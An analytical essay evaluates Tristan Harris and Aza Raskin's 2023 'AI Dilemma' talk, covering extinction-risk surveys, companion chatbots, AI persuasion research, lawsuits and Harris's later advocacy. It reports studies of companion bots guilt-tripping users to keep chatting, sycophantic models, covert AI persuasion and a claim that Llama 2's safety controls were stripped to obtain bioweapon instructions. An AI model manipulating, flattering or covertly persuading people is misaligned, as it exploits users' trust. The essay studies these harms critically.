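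Two parts of the 2019 argument hold despite these differences, because neither depends on what the software maximises. A company that slows down alone still loses business to its rivals, and rules are still easier to make before people depend on a product. Raskin's rule that uncoordinated races end in tragedy is too broad, since companies also race to make better batteries, mostly to everyone's benefit. Races turn out badly when companies can rush and leave others to bear much of the harm. How badly they turn out depends on how likely a disaster is, and Harris relied on a survey for that likelihood.

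### The claim about half of AI researchers

Harris said near the start of the talk, and again later, that half of AI researchers believed there was a 10 percent or greater chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. He asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who made it thought it had a 10 percent chance of crashing. The statistic suited the talk poorly because it concerned the kind of scenario that Raskin soon said they had not come to discuss, the "AGI apocalypse", in which AI surpasses humans and escapes their control. The case for slower deployment rested mostly on more immediate dangers.

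The figure came from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in the summer of 2022. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 responded, or 17 percent. It put most questions to random subsets of the respondents. The 162 who answered the question Harris cited estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10 percent.

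Harris left out disempowerment, which made the result sound more specific than it was. The answers were also inconsistent. Another group, asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route, gave a median of 5 percent, lower than the median for loss of control alone. Loss of control is only one of those routes, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be noise, or that a more detailed story seems more believable.

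Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, criticized the claim in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had noted that only 81 people put the probability at 10 percent or higher. Weiss-Blatt thought it was quite a stretch to present them as half of all AI researchers. But because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, 162 answers are enough to estimate the views of all 738 respondents to within about eight percentage points. There is more uncertainty about how the 83 percent of invited people who did not respond would have answered.

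A larger survey in October 2023, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave similar results. It received answers from 2,778 researchers, 15 percent of those contacted. Of the 661 who answered the loss-of-control question, 51 percent put the probability at 10 percent or more. That share was 47 and 41 percent for two other wordings of the extinction question, and 38 percent for a broader question about "extremely bad" outcomes, which went to everyone. Harris's "half" was therefore still accurate for the question he had cited, but that question gave the highest figure of the four.

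Katja Grace, who led both surveys, responded to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take part. She wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95 percent of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 percent, the same as the whole group. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it undermines the comparison with aircraft engineers, because people who had barely considered the question are not much like engineers who have tested the plane.

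Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that some of them required people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. The broader question required that assumption, but the one Harris cited did not. Dietterich also complained that few respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, which is harder to answer. Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers are not expert forecasters and that small changes in wording change their answers. They also cite a 2022 study in which AI experts gave a median estimate of a 3 percent chance of extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 0.38 percent.

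Researchers at University College London instead asked AI researchers what worried them most. Only about 3 percent of 3,718 answers named existential risk, according to Karanam in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 percent. The two results are compatible, since someone can think extinction is possible and still worry more about fraud. But anyone who firmly believed in a 10 percent chance of extinction would probably mention it first, so many researchers may not hold their probability estimates firmly.

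The 2023 survey also gave little support to a general slowdown. When asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 35 percent of respondents chose a slower pace and 39 percent a faster one. Harris wanted to slow only deployment, but the question did not distinguish deployment from research. Respondents agreed more widely on safety research, which 70 percent wanted society to prioritise more.

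Estimates near 10 percent have since become more familiar. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described public alarm at learning that leading AI researchers discuss odds of 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10 percent if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, and at 2 percent if it progresses slowly. These estimates are judgements about systems that do not yet exist, whereas an aircraft's safety record comes from real flights. Even a 2 percent chance would justify precautions, so Harris could have made his case without comparing AI to a plane.

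### The charge of alarmism

Shortly before the San Francisco talk, Steven Levy of *Wired* heard a version in New York that opened by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. He agreed that companies should be thoughtful about releasing AI, but found it "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse", according to Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*.

Harris and Raskin had partly answered Levy in the talk. They said AI would bring real medical and scientific benefits, that research should continue, and that they did not have all the answers. They were also trying to warn people before AI became entangled with society, so they had to describe harms that had not happened yet, and a calm list of possibilities might have changed nothing. But Levy objected to how they presented the danger, and a few qualifications do not offset an opening about nuclear weapons.

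Weiss-Blatt went further and called the talk "Panic-as-a-Business". She wrote that Harris and Raskin, as in *The Social Dilemma*, had treated software as a monster with godlike power and presented disputed claims about cause and effect as facts. Her main example was their name for the new models, "Gollem-class AIs", after the clay figure that comes to life in Jewish folklore. Harris had told the audience that he did not mean the models had minds or goals of their own, though he and Raskin also called them aliens and monsters.

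She also argued that the talk distracted people from real problems such as deepfakes, bias and cybersecurity. This is her weakest point, because Harris and Raskin spent much of the talk on cloned voices, automated hacking and a chatbot that gave a user posing as a child advice about sex with an adult. Her criticism of the survey is stronger. The journalist Kara Swisher challenged Harris on it after the New York presentation, pointing out that it had about 150 responses and no peer review. "Don't trust one survey," he replied, according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023). Weeks later he, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari published a *New York Times* essay that repeated the survey and the plane analogy.

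The research has since passed peer review, and the larger survey supports the number, but Harris had neither when he repeated the claim. Weiss-Blatt noted that in 2022 he had told the television programme *60 Minutes* that inflammatory language gets shared more. She thought he was now using the kind of language he had accused the platforms of rewarding.

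## What the 2023 talk predicted, and where Harris has taken the argument since

"The AI Dilemma" made three testable forecasts: chatbot makers would compete to become people's closest companions, AI would become more persuasive than any human, and 2024 would be "the last human election". The first two have largely come true, though partly for reasons that Harris and Raskin did not give. The third has little support so far.

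### The race to intimacy

Harris and Raskin expected the race for attention to become a race to intimacy, won by whichever chatbot held the "primary intimate relationship" in someone's life. Harris cited Replika, an app that offers a chatbot as a friend, and Snapchat's My AI. Raskin's test of My AI, in which he posed as a 13-year-old, exposed a safety failure but showed little about attachment. Harris addressed the forecast more directly when he said that My AI would still answer after a child's real friends had stopped for the night at 10 p.m.

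Many young people now use chatbots this way. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Among American adults who use the internet, 27 percent have significant emotional or social dealings with AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026).

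But few of these relationships seem to be the main one in a person's life. About 93 percent of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and in most countries people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers could not tell whether their loneliness was a cause or a result of using the chatbot.

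There is better evidence that some products try to hold on to their users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In more than a third, the bot tried to make the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss, or used another appeal to stay. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger more than enjoyment. The tactics also made them more inclined to quit the app, so a company that prolongs conversations this way risks losing customers.

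Flattery carries less of that risk, because people like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

Whether companies build chatbots to prolong use is harder to establish. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap* asserts that they do. It says companies have found that emotionally dependent users keep chatting, and that the chats supply data that makes the products more powerful. OpenAI says it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Both accounts are consistent with what happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much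 weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up ratings. Training the model to win approval had created a product that people might return to for the wrong reasons, whether or not anyone meant to increase use.

A chatbot company pays for the computing power behind every reply, so a flat subscription gives it a reason to want people to chat less, but heavy users can still be more profitable if they stay subscribed longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs one cent to answer. Someone who sends 500 messages a month leaves the company $15, and someone who sends 1,500 leaves it $5. If the lighter user cancels after three months, while the heavier one becomes attached and stays for a year, the company makes $45 from the first and $60 from the second.

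Subscriptions, which Harris praised in 2019, therefore weaken the incentive to maximise minutes but still give companies a good reason to cultivate users' attachment. Replika has sold subscriptions that unlock a romantic relationship with the bot. Advertising also restores the incentive to maximise minutes. If each message earned two cents from advertisers, every extra one would add a cent of profit. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, so its promise about time spent now conflicts with its incentive to earn advertising revenue.

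### Lawsuits and the comparison with social media

Families have sued over the design of chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after extensive and sexually explicit conversations with bots on Character.AI, a companion platform. His case is central to a group of lawsuits that, according to Futurism, accuse the company of releasing a reckless product that emotionally and sexually abused minors. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Setzer's mother and other families, so no jury decided whether the bots had caused his death.

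The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company replied that he had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. As in New Mexico's case against Meta, much depends on what the company told the public, and the states could win that part of the case without proving that ChatGPT makes people dependent.

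State legislators are also writing chatbot bills, often borrowing from social media law. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 such bills and argues that many of them copy rules that have already failed, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose, who writes for the technology policy think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, considers chatbots and social media vastly different products. Ambrose urges policymakers to drop the "addiction" narrative and stop scapegoating sycophancy, the habit of flattering users. Ambrose prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards, but accepts that recent child suicides show a clear need for effective rules.

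Ambrose is right that "addiction" is too strong a word for the evidence. A third of young people use AI as a companion, but that does not mean they are all unable to stop. The advice about sycophancy is less convincing, because flattery made people in Cheng's experiments more willing to come back.

Others compare AI to social media much as Harris does. AIBM (2025), a research institute focused on boys and men, wrote that policymakers who had watched social media grow without guardrails should act before "synthetic intimacy" shapes a generation. It called the evidence weak and the potential benefits significant, but still wanted companies to prove a product's safety before scaling it. Harris proposed something similar in 2023, though AIBM was more open about how little anyone knows.

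McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies were trying to word state safety laws so that they exempt some key products. Harris and Raskin had warned about entanglement, in which society comes to depend on a product, but lobbying can weaken a law well before that happens.

### Persuasion better than any human's

Raskin called the second forecast AlphaPersuade, after AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that became better than any human at the board game Go by playing against itself. In his version, each of two AI systems receives a secret topic and tries to get the other to say positive things about it. To win, a system has to model its opponent's goals and work out how to steer it. He said this was already possible and would produce a better persuader than any known human.

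*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI had reached that level. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted about a neutral topic. The humans arguing for the proposals included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes. Relative to the comparison group, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points further.

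The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders, and none exceeded the AI average. Eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, did not significantly improve their results. In a final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

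Raskin was therefore right about the result, at least in text, but wrong about how it would come about. Nobody had trained the models on his game. They were general-purpose commercial models that the researchers had instructed to argue with information. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It seems to have won by supplying more facts and arguments than a person can type, with no sign of the special insight into an opponent that Raskin described.

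That is only partly reassuring, because chatbots don't have to be slowed down outside a laboratory. The effects can also last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 study of British political opinions, found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained a month later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour as well.

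Raskin expected the greatest influence to come from bots that befriend people and try to persuade them for years. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a shorter version of this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Opinion moved by about one point after eight weeks, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

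This result is good evidence against the idea that a hidden persuader is the most dangerous kind. It also fits what Hackenburg and colleagues found, since a chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't present a large number of arguments. It does not rule out Raskin's scenario, because eight weeks with an assistant is very different from years with a companion that someone loves.

Open persuasion requires people to agree to the conversation. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the United States and Britain found political outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when it was meant to persuade them. Persuasive intent also made people in Britain less willing to take part. Participants in persuasion experiments have already agreed to talk, so a campaign that sent the same chatbot to millions of voters should expect a smaller effect per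 voter contacted.

### "The last human election"

Raskin meant that humans would remain as figureheads while the side with more computing power won, not that an AI would stand for president. Campaigns had been testing rival versions of their messages since about 2012. He predicted that AI would now write the messages, produce the images and video, test them on the whole population and run bots that built relationships with voters "over the next six years". He added that loneliness would become the largest national security threat.

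Taken literally, a claim that 2024 would be the last human election is a prediction about later elections, so an ordinary election in 2024 doesn't refute it. Research on 2024 does show how far AI had come by the supposed turning point. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no deceptive intent in half the cases they examined, and thought that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute's security research centre found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the American result, though it said there was too little data on real voters' behaviour to settle the matter.

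Both looked mainly at fake content, while Raskin's forecast depended more on conversation. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of conversation in *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*. Before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around 10 points.

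Effects of that size could decide a close election if a campaign could get enough undecided voters to chat. But none of these studies connects computing power with winning. Rival campaigns can rent the same models, and if both do, much of the effect should cancel out. Raskin's forecast depends on one side having a large and lasting advantage. That is possible if a company or government keeps its best model to itself, but he gave no reason to expect it by 2024.

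### From slower deployment to a race for superintelligence

Within two weeks of the San Francisco talk, Harris went beyond his call for slower deployment when he and Raskin signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. In September 2023, Harris spoke at a closed Senate forum on AI. According to *The Washington Post*, he said his organisation had removed the safety controls from Meta's Llama 2 model for $800 and obtained instructions for making a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that people could find such information online.

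By late 2025, Harris had a different account of what the companies wanted. On the podcast The Diary of a CEO, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said they were really racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of mental work, rather than to provide chatbots. He said they were starting with programming because it would let them automate AI research. A laboratory with a few thousand human researchers could then run 100 million artificial ones. In his account, companies and governments believed that whoever got there first would dominate the economy and the battlefield, so they worried less about job losses or security risks than about coming second.

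This makes the race to intimacy a side effect. In an April 2026 interview on the Making Sense podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Harris attributed teenage suicides, mass unemployment and stolen intellectual property to "the arms race dynamic". That explanation is too broad to help much in choosing remedies. The maker of a small companion app can exploit lonely people without trying to build AGI, and a laboratory could stop courting lonely people while still racing to build it. The two races would be connected if intimate chats yield valuable training data, as the Center argues, but the Center only asserts this.

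Harris also told Making Sense that "literally everything that we said was going to happen happened" with social media, then conceded that they had got only the general direction right. Even that overstates their record, given the research on YouTube and extremism. He was more candid about AI. He now says he was wrong in about 2015, when he went to a conference of effective altruists and was frustrated that they worried about a "virtual risk" while social media was already out of control.

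His best new argument in that interview is that a cancer drug cannot stop an engineered pathogen, which could destroy the world in which the drug was useful. Large benefits therefore do not by themselves justify accepting a catastrophic risk. How much delay is worth accepting still depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and going slowly means that some people will die waiting for a drug.

Harris appears in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher that opened in cinemas on 27 March 2026. Roher, who is about to become a father, asks people in AI whether it is a good time to have a child. He hears first from those who fear the technology, then from those who welcome it. Harris hopes the film will do for AI what *The Day After* did for nuclear war. He says that Ronald Reagan was depressed for weeks after seeing that film, and that it helped prepare the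 way for Reagan's summit with Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik.

By September 2026, Harris was describing a race of companies, countries and egos, according to TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies, Countries* (2026). A month later, in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he said the race would change once people feared everyone losing more than losing to a rival. The earlier example of two companies deciding whether to release early shows why this could work, since each preferred to wait once the risk was high enough. But a company that still thinks the risk is small would carry on. Harris therefore also wants governments to agree on limits, which he called "red lines" in his March 2026 interview with The Great Simplification.

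### What he asks for now

The Center for Humane Technology published its AI Roadmap in April 2026, with seven principles that it says policymakers and designers can put into practice through laws, product design and social norms (*Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, 2026). The principles call for independent safety testing, a duty of care to the public, design that protects people from emotional dependence, and international limits on AI. They also cover jobs, personal rights and the concentration of power.

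The roadmap calls for special protections for children around human-like design. The campaign built around the film is blunter. On its page for *The AI Doc*, Center for Humane Technology says that AI "must not be designed to mimic humanity". Taken literally, that would rule out a language tutor with a friendly voice, perhaps including the Spanish tutor that Raskin told his 2023 audience he had made with ChatGPT.

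A wider coalition makes some of the same demands in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories range from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The declaration would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Harris asked for much less in March 2023 and wanted research to continue. The declaration would also require companies to test chatbots before release for specific harms, such as increased suicidal thoughts. This partly fills a gap in the 2023 talk, which didn't specify what a company would have to prove.

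Some of Harris's 2019 remedies survive in altered form in the declaration or the roadmap. He had wanted a fiduciary duty strict enough to outlaw the platforms' business model. The declaration applies such duties only to AI that does the work of professions that already have them, such as law, finance and therapy. The roadmap's duty of care is looser but covers more people, because a company would owe it to the public, including scam victims, as well as to its users. The seven principles omit his proposal to treat platforms like energy utilities, with a cap on what they earn from heavy use. That proposal would suit ad-funded chatbots better than most of what replaced it.

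The Center for Humane Technology is also trying to influence lawmakers directly through its *AI Legislative Guide*, which explains the main issues to their offices and advises them on how to talk about these issues with voters. The Center's clearest practical contribution so far has been the technical advice it gave to the lawyers for Setzer's mother in the case that Character.AI and Google settled.
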